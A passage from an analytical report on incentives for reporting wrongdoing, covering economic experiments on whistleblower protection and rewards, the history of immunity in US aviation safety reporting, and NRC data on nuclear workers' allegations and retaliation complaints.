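| Reports that were true | 71% | 58% | 54% | 76% |
| Reports that prosecutors investigated | 93% | 65% | 79% | 79% |

Protecting workers who made any report led to more true reports and many more false ones, mainly from weak workers who wanted to save their jobs. Prosecutors responded by investigating fewer reports. Employers got away with 38 per cent of their offences, compared with 29 per cent when workers had no protection, and they offended no less often. Employers with a strong worker broke the rule 56 per cent of the time, up from 42 per cent, but this rise could be due to chance.

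The payoffs help to explain why prosecutors became less willing to investigate. A prosecutor lost 20 points for investigating an innocent employer. If the employer was guilty, he lost 10 points for investigating and 20 for doing nothing. A prosecutor who cared only about his own points should therefore have investigated only if he thought a report had more than a two-thirds chance of being true. Without protection, 71 per cent of reports were true, but the share fell below two-thirds when any report earned protection.

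False reports cannot be the whole explanation. When employees were protected only if the offence was confirmed, false reports became rare and 76 per cent of reports were true. Yet prosecutors still investigated only 79 per cent of reports, the same share as when barely half were true. Mechtenberg and colleagues suggest that prosecutors may underestimate reports from protected employees even when few are false. In an earlier version of the paper, Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2017) attributed the problem to fraudulent claims and concluded that a stricter standard eased it. The stricter standard reduced rule-breaking by employers compared with protecting every investigated report. But a real employee might have to wait a long time for a court to confirm the offence. A German geriatric nurse who had truthfully reported her employer lost in several national courts before the European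 Court of Human Rights upheld her protection.

The main comparison is also a poor match for most jobs, because the weak workers expected dismissal whatever they did. In two further groups, replacements were no better than the weak workers, so these workers risked their jobs by reporting. Employers dismissed 18 per cent of unprotected weak workers who kept quiet and 77 per cent of those who reported. Only 48 per cent of weak workers reported a real offence without protection, while 95 per cent did so with it. With protection, employers matched with weak workers also broke the rule less often, 32 per cent of the time instead of 50. A technician whose job is safe as long as he says nothing is in much the same position, so the case for protecting him is stronger than the headline result suggests.

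False reports remained common in these groups, at 61 per cent for protected weak workers whose employer had done nothing wrong. But employees in this experiment lost nothing by making a false report, and they met a different employer in the next round. Mechtenberg and colleagues expect fewer false reports in real workplaces, where they can damage a person's prospects and standing with colleagues. The results show that people will make false claims to save a job when they lose nothing by it, but a regulator cannot use the results to predict how many false reports to expect.

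A safety regulator also has more reason to tolerate false reports. If the prosecutor had lost 100 points instead of 20 for missing a real offence, he would have done better to investigate whenever more than about 18 per cent of reports were true. Even the least reliable reports in the experiment were true much more often than that.

### Money and public approval

In *Motivating Whistleblowers*, Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2020) asked whether rewards still work when witnesses care what other people think of them. They recruited 471 students at the University of California, Santa Barbara, and put them into firms of a manager and two employees, alongside six members of the public. A manager could double the firm's shared fund by solving hard multiplication problems or by breaking the law, which cost each member of the public 2 points. The employees shared half of the fund, so they profited from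 the offence. A report cost the employee who made it 5 points and the manager 14.

Employees said in advance whether they would report the manager for breaking the law. In some groups, an employee who reported received a reward of 10 points, for a net gain of 5. In some groups, members of the public could send the whistleblower a smiling or frowning face. The researchers also varied whether members of the public knew that the offence cost them money.

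| Employees willing to report | No reward, no faces | Reward, no faces | Faces, no reward | Faces and reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public unaware of the harm | 19% | 59% | 9% | 40% |
| Public aware of the harm | 23% | 21% | 18% | 57% |

Rewards greatly increased willingness to report in three of the four comparisons. The exception was when the public knew of the harm but could not comment, and Butler and colleagues can only speculate about the reason. The groups were small, with 20 to 34 employees in each, so a few different decisions would have changed the percentages noticeably. In an experiment that Butler and colleagues review, Schmolke and Utikal found that even modest rewards increased reporting.

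This experiment gave no sign that payment makes whistleblowers look greedy and so deprives them of the public approval that would otherwise encourage them, as many critics of rewards expect. When the public knew of the harm, the prospect of being judged raised paid employees' willingness to report from 21 to 57 per cent and made little difference to unpaid employees. When the public did not know, the prospect of being judged made employees less willing to report. Outsiders cannot see the damage from a skipped inspection until the equipment fails, so a technician who reports one may have good reason to want his name kept secret.

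The experiment provides little evidence about deterrence. Only 8 per cent of the 103 managers broke the law. Managers seemed to break it less often where employees could earn a reward, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

### Students and technicians

The stakes in all these experiments were tiny. In the cartel experiment 200 points were worth one euro, so leniency saved a seller from a one-euro fine. The dismissed employee in Hamburg lost less than three euros, and only if the computer selected that round for payment. A technician who may lose his career could respond much more strongly to a promise of protection, or could be too frightened to rely on it. The experiments are therefore better evidence on the direction of an effect than on its size.

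The same rules and stakes produced different results in Rome and Stockholm. Among newly matched sellers in Rome, 71 per cent tried to form a cartel under fines alone and 22 per cent under leniency. In Stockholm the figures were 66 and 53 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. In a 2009 version of the paper, Spagnolo, Fridolfsson and colleagues suggested that culture may affect which policy works best.

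Participants were also mostly strangers, and even weak loyalty seems to matter. Butler and colleagues tried to create loyalty by having the members of each firm guess together which of two artists had painted a picture, then solve arithmetic problems for shared earnings. Employees who had gained more from their teammates' answers were less willing to report the manager afterwards. Mechtenberg and colleagues cite a 2013 experiment by Reuben and Stephenson, which found that people reported misbehaviour less often in groups their members had formed themselves. Abbink and Wu (2017) found that amnesty and rewards strongly deterred bribery between people who met once, but had only a limited effect when the same people kept dealing with each other. Leniency may therefore have less effect in a maintenance crew that has worked together for years than these experiments suggest.

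The experimenters also defined wrongdoing unambiguously. In Hamburg, employers chose between a "circle" and a "triangle", and the instructions said that a law forbade the triangle. Nobody had to judge whether a shortcut was reckless or normal for the workshop, and no investigator reached the wrong conclusion. Every employee who made a false report knew it was false, whereas in a real plant some unfounded reports come from people who honestly misunderstood what they saw.

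None of the main experiments combined the two risks that the technician faces, punishment for an offence and dismissal for reporting it. The sellers who confessed to price-fixing had no employer who could dismiss them, and the employees in Hamburg and Santa Barbara had committed no offence of their own. So these experiments did not test whether a job guarantee would persuade an offender to report when leniency alone had failed.

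## Aviation reports before and after immunity changed

A pilot who admits a mistake can lose a licence and a career, so aviation shows how people respond to promises of protection when the stakes are high. US regulators have changed those promises several times since 1956, and protection for Danish and Dutch air traffic controllers has also changed. Comparing reports before and after each change is only a rough test of its effect, because nobody knew how many incidents went unreported, and regulators often changed several things at once.

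### Near collisions, 1956 to 1971

The first US reporting scheme offered pilots secrecy but only limited immunity. In February 1956 the Civil Aeronautics Board, worried by a rise in near collisions between aircraft, invited pilots to report them, anonymously if they wished. It promised to keep their identities secret and not to use the reports in disciplinary proceedings. But it could still punish a pilot who had reported a violation if it learned of the violation in some other way. The scheme ended in July 1959. According to the FAA's *Special Civil Air Regulation SR-416A* (1959), the Board had concluded that further reports would only repeat what it already knew. The newly created FAA preferred to investigate each near collision itself and take enforcement action when it thought this was appropriate.

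The FAA kept asking for voluntary reports but came to believe that many people didn't report for fear of punishment, and that those who did often left out useful detail. It therefore offered immunity in its *Near Midair Collision Study* (1968) for one year from 1 January 1968. If anyone involved in a near collision reported it, the FAA would take no action against any of the people involved, even if the report or a later investigation revealed a violation. The policy made no exception for recklessness. The FAA would also withhold names from the public on request, although its own staff would know them.

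Under this immunity, one pilot's report also protected the other pilot and the controller, so nobody had to choose between reporting honestly and protecting colleagues. A leniency programme that rewards only the first to confess gives the others no such protection.

The FAA continued the policy after the first year, and its *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1969) extended it to the end of 1971 so that the agency could measure the effect of changes it had made to reduce collisions. The FAA then let the immunity lapse. According to its official chronology, quoted in Get the Flick's *FAA History Lesson -- December 31* (2007), it saw no need to continue because later reports had confirmed the findings from 1968. In a new edition of *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1972), the FAA still encouraged reports and said it would respond with corrective action "of a positive rather than disciplinary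 nature", but it no longer promised immunity.

Eisenbraun (1980) says in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, a law journal's history of the period, that reports then fell dramatically and that the FAA abandoned the scheme because so few came in. This is weak evidence because he gives no counts and says that the FAA revoked the immunity after about a year, when its own circulars show that it lasted for four. He was also relying on 1979 congressional testimony by John Winant, the president of a business aviation association, who was arguing to keep a later form of immunity. The FAA's own explanation does not mention a fall in reports, although they could have fallen afterwards.

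Even a full set of yearly counts would be hard to interpret. When the FAA granted immunity in 1968, it also told controllers to stop asking pilots who mentioned a close call whether they wanted to file an official report. From then on, pilots had to say explicitly that they were reporting a near collision. This change probably reduced the number of reports, while a postage-free form and the publicity around the study probably increased it.

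Record-keeping can affect report counts as much as any of this. After the US government fired three-quarters of its air traffic controllers during a strike in 1981, the FAA often cited a falling number of near-collision reports as evidence that flying was still safe. A consumer group obtained the raw reports from three of the agency's nine regions and found that many had never entered the database. Moore (1987) told Congress in *Aviation Safety* that the FAA then raised its count for 1983 from 286 to 475 and for 1984 from 299 to 589. The 1984 count almost doubled without any new reports from pilots. Pilots' reports later fell from 758 in 1985 to 102 in 2011, according to the US government table *Number of Pilot-Reported Near Midair Collisions (NMAC) by Degree of Hazard*, but the table cannot show how much of that fall came from safer flying.

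The 1968 reports were also a poor guide to where aircraft collided. Most of the hazardous near collisions reported were in congested airspace near large airports with air traffic control. But the National Transportation Safety Board found that most of that year's 38 actual collisions happened in uncongested airspace at or near airports without air traffic control. All 71 people killed were in private or business aircraft. Near collisions may be more common at busy airports, where controllers and crews often notice the danger in time. Private pilots at small airfields may also have rarely sent in reports, with or without immunity.

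Britain declined to run a similar test. In May 1971 a member of parliament, Norman Tebbit, asked the government to suspend discipline for a trial period to find out how common near collisions were. The minister replied that there was no evidence that discipline deterred pilots from reporting, according to Hansard (1971), the parliamentary record. Tebbit said that controllers had told him it did.

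### The FAA's programme and the move to NASA

In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing 92 people. Other pilots had already reported the hazard to their own company, but according to NASA (2021) there was no way to pass such information to other airlines. The FAA responded in May 1975 with the Aviation Safety Reporting Program, which accepted reports on any safety problem. The program gave immunity to people who reported promptly and to others involved in the same incident, except in cases of recklessness, gross negligence, wilful misconduct, crime or an accident.

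Most aviation organisations opposed the programme despite the immunity. They had cooperated with the FAA's study of near collisions and believed the agency had manipulated or left out data they gave it. The main pilots' union wanted a third party to process the reports and keep the names secret.

The FAA therefore asked NASA, a research agency with no power to punish anyone, to take over. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System opened on 15 April 1976 and received 1,464 reports in its first quarter, according to *NASA aviation safety reporting system*, an early account of the project. That is almost 6,000 a year, when the designers had expected about 2,000. Eisenbraun says reports rose roughly tenfold when NASA took over, which would mean the FAA's own programme had been receiving about 600 a year.

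This is the best evidence from aviation that the recipient matters, because the immunity hardly changed. But the recipient was not the only difference. NASA also promised to remove names, and the FAA had gained the main organisations' support before the launch by agreeing that the database would not identify airlines or aircraft models. Those organisations then urged their members to take part. The FAA's programme was also less than a year old when NASA replaced it, so many pilots may not have got round to using it.

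People involved at the time disagreed about how much the immunity contributed. Winant testified in 1979 that the FAA, the industry and the system's managers had all considered it an "absolutely critical incentive". But William Reynard, who directed NASA's reporting office, writes in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* that the aviation community had not specifically asked for protection from discipline in 1975 and 1976, and that the FAA had simply offered it. Winant was defending the immunity when it was under threat, so he had a reason to stress its importance.

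### The dispute over blanket immunity

In March 1979 Langhorne Bond, the head of the FAA, announced that he would abolish what he called "blanket immunity". NASA would still keep names secret, but the FAA would punish violations it discovered by other means, even if someone had reported them. This would have brought back the terms of 1956.

Bond argued that immunity was undermining enforcement. The FAA had completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, and he said immunity had blocked another 116. At least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to protect themselves by filing a report whenever they might have come close to a violation. He also thought the FAA could manage without the system, because it already knew about most of the problems people reported.

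Congressman John Burton, who chaired the subcommittee that oversaw the FAA, disputed these figures. He found that about 28 per cent of the blocked cases had failed because the FAA did not ask NASA about a report within the 45 days allowed, and that about another 40 per cent involved faults in the FAA's own equipment or procedures. John Leyden, president of the controllers' union, objected that controllers would be reluctant to report candidly if doing so could implicate a colleague or a pilot. Eisenbraun considered this a misunderstanding, since the FAA would never see the names in a report, but controllers who believed otherwise would still have stayed silent.

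The dispute also produced a rare estimate of how many incidents people reported. When the FAA was investigating a possible violation, it asked NASA whether anyone had filed a report about it. NASA's staff examined about 3,300 of these queries from 1978 and found a matching report for 175, or about one in twenty, even with immunity for everyone involved. Some of these incidents may not have been violations, and some pilots may not have realised they had done anything wrong.

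Airline pilots seem to have reported much more often. If immunity blocked 116 cases and the FAA completed 324, reports protected about a quarter of the airline pilots the agency would otherwise have pursued. The share falls to about a fifth if we leave out the cases in which the FAA asked too late. Some airlines handed out blank forms, which may explain part of the difference.

Defenders of immunity used the same 175 matches to argue that it did little harm. They said that only about 3 per cent of the 5,500 reports a year related to enforcement. But the 3,300 queries appear to have been a one-third sample, in which case the share would be nearer 10 per cent. Eisenbraun added that immunity could encourage reports that involved no violation, because people often can't tell whether they have broken a rule.

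Bond eventually accepted a compromise, which took effect on 1 July 1979. It replaced the immunity with a waiver of sanction, which protected only the person who filed the report. A new regulation also barred the FAA from using the reports, or anything derived from them, for enforcement unless they concerned crimes or accidents.

Eisenbraun expected the change to alter what the reports contained. One report had protected everyone involved in an incident, but now each person needed to file their own to be protected, so a single incident might produce several reports. Pilots the FAA had already found in violation also had less reason to report. The number of reports could therefore hold steady or rise while people disclosed fewer incidents.

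| | Before the compromise | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives protection | Everyone involved | Only those who file |
| What the FAA does about a reported violation | Drops the case | Investigates, and may record a violation |
| Earlier violations | Make no difference | Rule out the waiver |
| Deadline for reporting | 5 days, with 10 more for the details | 10 days |
| Reports per year | About 5,500 | About 17,500 on average to the mid-1990s |

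The last row combines several sources. NASA had received about 17,000 reports by the time of the compromise, and Reynard counted more than 297,000 after nineteen years. By 1997 the system was receiving about 32,000 a year, according to *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997). The system clearly survived the narrower waiver, which some of Bond's critics had feared would destroy it. But these averages cover sixteen years in which air traffic grew and more people heard about the system, so the number of reports could still have fallen in 1979 or 1980.

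### How a report is handled today

A co-pilot who sets the wrong altitude, so that the aircraft climbs 400 feet too high, has ten days to send NASA a report. A lawyer with a background in aviation reads it first. If it describes an accident, NASA forwards it to the National Transportation Safety Board, and if it describes a crime, to the Justice Department. In both cases his name stays on the report, and NASA writes to tell him that he has lost both the confidentiality and the waiver.

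Any other report goes to an analyst with expertise in that kind of flying or in air traffic control. The analyst may telephone the co-pilot for more detail, as analysts did for about 16 per cent of reports in 1979. The analyst then detaches the strip with the co-pilot's name, stamps it with the date and posts it back to him. NASA's staff also delete from the report the names of other people and companies, and anything that identifies the aircraft. In the system's early years they aimed to finish this within 72 hours, and they destroyed the original report after 45 days.

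From then on, the co-pilot holds the only proof that he filed a report. If the FAA learns about the climb from radar or another crew, it can investigate and record a violation, and he can then show the strip. The FAA will waive the penalty if the violation was inadvertent and involved no crime, accident or lack of competence, and if the agency has not found him in violation during the previous five years.

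Pilots can report as often as they like, as Flying magazine points out. The five-year limit applies to violations the FAA finds. The FAA records a violation even when it waives the penalty, so a second violation within five years can bring a fine or a suspension. The original compromise was harsher because it counted any violation the FAA had found since 1975.

Because accidents are excluded, protection depends partly on luck. If the co-pilot's aircraft narrowly misses another, he can have the waiver, but if the two collide he can't, even though he made the same mistake. For the same reason, David Marx objected to hospital rules that punished nurses according to the outcome.

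Confessing to a false signature could be riskier for an aircraft mechanic than staying silent. He would get no waiver, and if the lawyer who screened his report thought the signature was a federal crime, NASA would send the report to the Justice Department with his name on it.

The co-pilot's airline can still discipline him if it learns about the climb from its own records. NASA removes names, which keeps his report from his employer, but the employer may learn of a violation recorded by the FAA. Airlines also run their own reporting programmes. Duke (2001), in *A Long-Standing, Successful Aviation Safety Reporting System*, described British Airways' programme as a model for US airlines. By then, the airline had worked with its pilots' union for more than ten years to collect employees' safety reports.

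NASA says that it has received more than 1.4 million reports since 1976, has issued over 6,000 safety alerts and has never revealed a reporter's identity. NASA pays for the system's director, which NASA (2017) says assures independence and confidentiality, but the FAA still pays for most of the work through an agreement between the two agencies. The FAA, which pilots distrusted in 1975, could therefore weaken the system by cutting its budget. An advisory committee of pilots, controllers and other users offers some protection against this, and the FAA's *NASA Reporting* describes the committee as a major reason for the system's success.

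NASA also says that the system is not meant for whistleblowing or enforcement. A report is unlikely to help a mechanic who wants the FAA to act against a particular workshop, because NASA removes the workshop's name.

### Denmark and the Netherlands

The Danish authorities had to release incident reports in 1997, and in 1998 they received half as many reports as in 1996. This looks like the reverse of the American move to NASA, with reporting falling after people lost confidence that reports would stay private. But a published report can also expose its author to punishment, so the fall does not show whether people feared publicity or discipline.

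A Danish law of 2001 then made reporting compulsory, kept the reports confidential, exempted those who reported from punishment and made it an offence to breach the confidentiality. Because these provisions were introduced together, counts of later reports could not separate their effects. Compulsion could discourage silence by making failure to report an offence in itself. It may also make reporting easier to defend among colleagues, since a controller who reports an incident is only obeying the law.

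Sidney Dekker cited a 50 per cent fall in reports after Dutch prosecutors charged three air traffic controllers over a 1998 runway incident. The effect is hard to judge without the underlying counts, because chance could explain a fall from 20 reports a year to 10 but is very unlikely to explain one from 2,000 to 1,000.

### Immunity, confidentiality and the recipient

The American changes of 1976 and 1979 are the most useful to compare. In 1976 the immunity stayed much the same, but the rules on who received reports and how they were kept confidential changed, and reports rose about tenfold. In 1979 the immunity became much narrower, but NASA kept receiving reports and removing names, and the system kept growing. Together, these changes suggest that pilots cared more about who read their reports than about how many people the immunity covered.

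Reynard similarly thought that a reporting system might succeed without any waiver of penalties, but not without a promise that nobody would use the report against its author. He was hardly neutral, since he directed the system. The United States has not tested the idea since NASA took over. Bond's original plan would have tested it, because it kept the confidentiality and removed the waiver.

The fall in controllers' reports is some evidence against relying on confidentiality alone. Controllers wrote 44.5 per cent of the first 14,000 or so reports to NASA, roughly 200 a month. Many years later, the magazine Aviation Safety described a typical month in which they sent only a little over 50, while airline and air-taxi pilots sent more than 2,000. NASA had promised both groups the same confidentiality throughout. The immunity clause in the controllers' union contract lapsed in March 1981, which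 may have discouraged them from reporting. But the government fired most of them after a strike later that year, so the decline may have more to do with the new workforce or with bitterness over the strike.

The number of reports can also rise without more people confessing. Bond said that observers or other third parties had reported six out of ten incidents involving human error. Reynard wrote that human errors could be "found, and confessed to" in more than 70 per cent of reports. The two figures measure different things, and neither shows how many reports came from people who would otherwise have had something to hide. Some pilots also file reports as insurance. Aviation Safety advised its readers to carry a few blank forms, because "you never know when you might need one".

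A better test of a rule change would repeat the 1978 comparison. The FAA could take the incidents it discovered independently before and after the change, and check what share of them people had also reported. It would still learn little about violations that only the violator knew about, which are the ones a regulator most needs people to confess.

NASA's system can be useful even if people report only a small share of incidents. On a dark night near Las Vegas, a controller cleared a pilot to descend to 3,500 feet, and the pilot had to ask at least three times before learning that the minimum safe altitude was 4,800. His was the second report of the same problem. NASA alerted the FAA, which changed the procedure for everyone who flew there. False inspection records are harder to deal with because each one may conceal a different defect. If one technician confesses, the plant's managers can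 check his valve, but they still won't know which other valves went uninspected.

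## Nuclear regulators' records on employee concerns

American pilots can send their reports to NASA, but nuclear workers who want to report a problem outside their company usually go to the regulator, the NRC, which can fine their employer and ban the workers themselves from the industry. The law protects them against retaliation, but they have no equivalent of the pilots' waiver of penalties. The NRC publishes the number of these reports for every plant, along with what its inspectors found when the numbers looked worrying.

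### How a plant hears of problems

Most problems at a US plant never reach the NRC as complaints. A technician who finds a leaking valve or a wrong drawing enters it in the plant's corrective action programme, a log in which managers rank each problem and assign somebody to fix it. Plants deliberately set a low threshold for entries, and staff at a single site may make thousands a year.

An employee who doesn't trust their supervisor with a problem can take it to the employee concerns programme, an office outside the normal chain of command, or to the NRC, which calls such a report an allegation until it has established the facts. The agency keeps the names of employees who report concerns from its own inspectors, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #8*, and aims to resolve each case within 180 days.

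The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) doesn't always investigate allegations itself. In 2009 POGO, a US watchdog group, objected to a directive that told NRC staff to refer "as many allegations as possible" to the company concerned. The NRC still refers some. In 2024 it passed some workers' concerns to the managers of the St. Lucie plant in Florida and asked for a response. Even without a name, a referral may reveal who reported the problem. The NRC publishes no allegation figures for small users of radioactive material because their managers could easily work out who had complained.

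### Complaints of retaliation

The federal rule 10 CFR 50.7 forbids nuclear employers to retaliate against a worker for raising a safety concern with them or with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC calls retaliation "discrimination" and counts changes to pay or conditions as well as dismissal. It can fine the employer, but a worker who wants to be reinstated has to bring a separate case through the Labor Department. An employer may still dismiss a worker who has raised a concern if it has a legitimate reason unrelated to that concern.

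In May 1996 the NRC issued a policy statement asking companies to maintain a safety-conscious work environment, where staff raise concerns without fear of retaliation. Managers in such a workplace also review concerns promptly and tell the people who raised them the outcome, according to *Defining a Safety-Conscious Work Environment*, an article in the safety trade magazine ISHN. A policy statement is not a regulation, so the NRC can't fine a company merely because its staff are afraid to raise concerns.

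Retaliation was the largest category of complaint about reactors in 2024, according to the NRC's *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report*. To get an investigation, a worker has to give facts suggesting that he raised a safety concern, that his employer took action against him, that those responsible knew about the concern, and that they acted at least partly because of it. Only 41 per cent of the retaliation complaints about reactors met this standard.

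By the end of April 2025, the NRC had upheld none of the retaliation complaints from 2024. It had closed only 26 per cent of those that met the standard, since an investigation can take a year. In 83 per cent of the closed cases, the worker had withdrawn. The NRC gives only percentages, but they would fit 6 closed cases out of 23, with 5 withdrawals.

Some complaints go to mediation instead. The NRC offered it in 18 cases in 2024, and both sides agreed in eight. By mid-April 2025, one of the eight had settled and two remained open, although about half of mediated cases have settled in the past. When the parties settle, the NRC drops the investigation and takes no action over retaliation. A worker may be much better off with a settlement than with a finding two years later, but after a settlement his colleagues never learn whether the company broke the rule.

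The lack of upheld complaints is therefore weak evidence that retaliation is rare. It is also weak evidence that the NRC ignores retaliation, because many complaints don't link how workers were treated to anything they reported. Someone deciding whether to speak up will probably notice only that others have complained and that none of their complaints were upheld.

### Who gets credit for a confession

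The NRC's treatment of misconduct depends heavily on who discovers it. When the agency considers fining a company for a wilful violation, it asks whether the company found the problem itself and whether the company corrected it promptly and thoroughly. A company that did both normally pays no fine. A company that did only one pays the standard penalty, and a company that did neither pays twice that.

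The NRC staff paper *Proposed Enforcement Policy Revisions* says a company should normally get credit for finding a problem before it causes an event, even if it missed earlier chances to find it. A technician who signed for an unchecked valve may therefore save his employer a fine by telling his supervisor before the valve fails.

The company may even escape a formal citation. Under the enforcement policy as it stood in August 2025, the NRC could leave a low-severity wilful violation uncited if all of the following held:

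- The company found the violation and promptly told the NRC.
- The person responsible held a low-level position.
- He acted alone, and poor supervision was not the cause.
- The company took remedial action strong enough to show other staff how serious the violation was, and so to deter them.

The last condition could work against the technician, because the company may have to punish him to receive the leniency that his confession earned. The policy doesn't require the company to dismiss him, and a suspension might be enough. But a manager who had promised not to punish people who confessed would find it harder to show that he had deterred everyone else.

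The technician comes under the deliberate misconduct rule, 10 CFR 50.5, which the NRC introduced in 1991 to let it act against individuals as well as companies. A parallel rule for spent-fuel storage, reproduced by CustomsMobile, defines deliberate misconduct as an intentional act that the person knows would put the company in violation or breach a procedure, which covers a false signature.

NRC staff acknowledged in their paper that they had no clear policy for people who report a problem and turn out to have broken the rules themselves. One such case had dragged on because the staff could not choose between encouraging reports and deterring misconduct. The staff concluded that someone who tells the NRC about their own deliberate misconduct is not protected from discipline for it.

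They nevertheless proposed to punish such people only rarely. Under their wording, the NRC would typically sanction a person only if he was a "licensee official", his actions appeared to warrant serious enforcement against the company, and he still worked in the industry or might return to it. "Licensee official" covers supervisors and some licence holders, such as reactor operators, but not ordinary technicians. Even an official might avoid a sanction if somebody more senior had ordered the misconduct.

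One industry commenter thought the proposal gave the impression that the NRC routinely pursues people who report problems. Another feared that workers would use retaliation claims to cover up their own misconduct. The staff replied that existing rules prevented this, and that they found only one or two cases a decade of deliberate misconduct by a person who had reported a problem.

The Commission approved the policy revision with edits, and it took effect on 27 February 2026 (NRC, 2026). The agency added instructions for these cases to its staff manual that July (NRC, *Enforcement Manual Change Notice*, 2026).

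So leniency can reach individuals as well as companies. A company can earn credit under published criteria, and a junior worker who goes to the NRC will probably avoid a sanction from the agency, though his employer can still dismiss him. He is in a similar position to the technician in the economists' example, who did not come forward when offered only amnesty.

The proposed wording also applied to people who bring allegations to the NRC. If a technician confesses only to his supervisor, as most companies would prefer, and the company then reports him, he may not count as one of these people. He could do better by going to the NRC first, although his employer might then lose credit for finding the problem. There are only one or two cases a decade, so he would have little evidence of how the NRC applies the policy.

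The company's credit may not be worth much money either. The NRC proposed 12 civil penalties in 2025, totalling $203,400, and none was against a reactor operator, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' summary, *NRC Annual Enforcement Report Shows Slight Decline in Escalated Enforcement Actions* (2026). Only two of the 12 involved wilfulness. A reactor company probably worries more about extra inspections, bad publicity and a long shutdown than about a fine of this size.

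Companies' reports about their own staff made up 48 per cent of the wrongdoing concerns that the NRC recorded in 2024. This category covers deliberate violations and careless disregard of the rules, including falsified records. The figure doesn't show how many cases began with a confession rather than an audit or a colleague's report.

Reports from companies fell by a third that year, while suspected violations raised by the NRC's own staff rose by 17 per cent. If misconduct had become rarer, NRC staff might also have found less of it. Companies may have become less forthcoming, or they may have had fewer cases to report while NRC inspectors looked harder.

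### What the number of allegations can reveal

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission received 261 allegations in 2024 and 268 in 2023. The number was considerably lower in the previous three years, with a low of roughly 170. About 22 per cent of the concerns about reactors over those five years proved justified, compared with 47 per cent of those about other users of radioactive material.

The number of allegations from a single plant depends partly on how many people work there and what they are doing. Workers at the two new reactors at Vogtle in Georgia made 38 allegations in 2021 but only 4 in 2024, after construction had finished. The NRC therefore sets a higher threshold for larger sites when it decides which plants to examine more closely. In 2024, the median reactor site had three allegations from its own workforce, and a site with two reactors had to have more than nine before the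 NRC would review it.

St. Lucie and the Quad Cities plant in Illinois passed their thresholds. The table, taken from the NRC's *Reactor Allegations by CY Received*, gives allegations from all sources outside the NRC for those two sites and two others.

| Plant | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| St. Lucie | 5 | 4 | 21 | 3 | 2 |
| Quad Cities | 1 | 3 | 11 | 3 | 1 |
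| Watts Bar | 7 | 12 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Palisades | 1 | 1 | 3 | 8 | 6 |

Ten of the concerns that workers at St. Lucie raised in 2024 were about a "chilling effect", the NRC's term for a belief that managers discourage people from raising safety concerns. Most involved the operations department, which runs the reactors. An NRC team interviewed about 75 people in that department and concluded that senior managers' behaviour had made most operators unwilling to take nuclear safety concerns up their chain of command.

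A routine inspection of the same plant, completed in June 2024, had reached a much more favourable conclusion. Inspectors interviewed 12 people from engineering, maintenance, chemistry and radiation protection, who said they could raise concerns without fear. Both conclusions could be correct, because none of the 12 worked in operations, the department with the most direct control over the reactors.

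Most of the 12 also hesitated to take nuclear safety concerns to the employee concerns programme. The programme's staff had noticed more concerns from operations but no complaints of retaliation, while the NRC received six such complaints. Workers who thought their managers had punished them for speaking up apparently preferred to tell someone outside the company. A plant that relied only on its internal figures would have concluded that it had no problem with retaliation.

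None of the six retaliation complaints succeeded, and a third of the people who made them chose not to pursue them. St. Lucie doesn't appear in the NRC's *Reactor Discrimination Allegations by CY Received*, which counts complaints from January 2022 to June 2026 that met the standard for investigation. So most of a department can be afraid to report safety concerns to their managers even when there is no retaliation case strong enough to investigate. A law that applies only when someone can prove retaliation would not have helped these operators.

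The NRC usually sends a company a public letter when it finds a "chilled" workplace, where employees are reluctant to raise safety concerns, and decides that the company needs to correct it. It sent no such letter to any plant in 2024, and at St. Lucie it relied on further inspections instead. In March 2025 inspectors spoke to 29 people there, mostly from operations, and found no new problems. The company had also commissioned two independent assessments since the previous autumn.

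Allegations about St. Lucie fell from 21 in 2024 to 3 in 2025. The fall could reflect better management, as the follow-up interviews suggest, or workers deciding that complaining to the NRC had achieved nothing. The interviews are better evidence than the number of allegations because inspectors questioned people who had not come forward, although employees who distrust the inspectors may not answer honestly.

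A high count of allegations can easily mislead. At Quad Cities, allegations from the workforce rose from 3 to 11 in a year, and more of them were about security than about any other department. Inspectors then held interviews and focus groups with 179 people and found that the environment was adequate and workers were comfortable raising concerns. The extra allegations may have come from workers who were willing to speak, or from a few people with an unrelated grievance.

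Nobody knows how many concerns workers never raised at all. A very low count of reported concerns could be more worrying than a high one, because a plant where everyone was too frightened to contact the regulator would never reach the threshold for a closer look. The NRC's routine inspections include interviews and might still detect the fear, but the St. Lucie inspection shows that this depends on whom the inspectors interview.

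### Millstone and Davis-Besse

The most serious American case of retaliation against nuclear workers occurred at Millstone, a three-reactor plant in Connecticut. In 1992 an engineer, George Galatis, noticed that staff at the oldest reactor were moving all of its hot fuel into a storage pool during refuelling. The plant's safety analysis was based on their normally moving only about a third. Staff also sometimes began moving the fuel much sooner after shutdown than the rules allowed. Galatis pressed his managers for well over a year before he went to the NRC, whose inspectors had known about the practice but had not stopped it.

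The company, Northeast Utilities, already had a record of retaliation. In 1993 the NRC had fined it $100,000 for the harassment of another engineer, Paul Blanch. The fine evidently did not change how managers treated people who raised concerns. The NRC came under intense pressure to act after Galatis's story appeared on the cover of *Time* in March 1996, and by the end of that month all three reactors were out of service.

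In October 1996 the NRC ordered the company to write a plan for handling employees' concerns and to pay for an independent overseer, whom the agency had to approve. The overseer, Little Harbor Consultants, interviewed workers and reported on whether they were willing to raise concerns and how managers treated those who did. One reactor restarted in 1998 and another in 1999, but the oldest did not restart.

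This was a far stronger incentive than the 1993 fine, because the company lost money every day the reactors stood idle. It also gave the NRC evidence that didn't depend on workers coming forward. But workers' improving answers before the restart are not entirely reliable, because they knew their jobs depended on the reactors reopening and some may have answered more favourably than they believed. The order also came after years of complaints, and it is unclear from this case whether the same oversight would have worked at a plant that was still earning money.

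At Davis-Besse in Ohio, the main failure was that nobody acted on what staff had reported, whereas Millstone's engineers met hostility. In March 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found that leaking boric acid had eaten a cavity about the size of a football into the reactor's steel lid. Only a stainless-steel lining less than a centimetre thick held back the high-pressure water inside.

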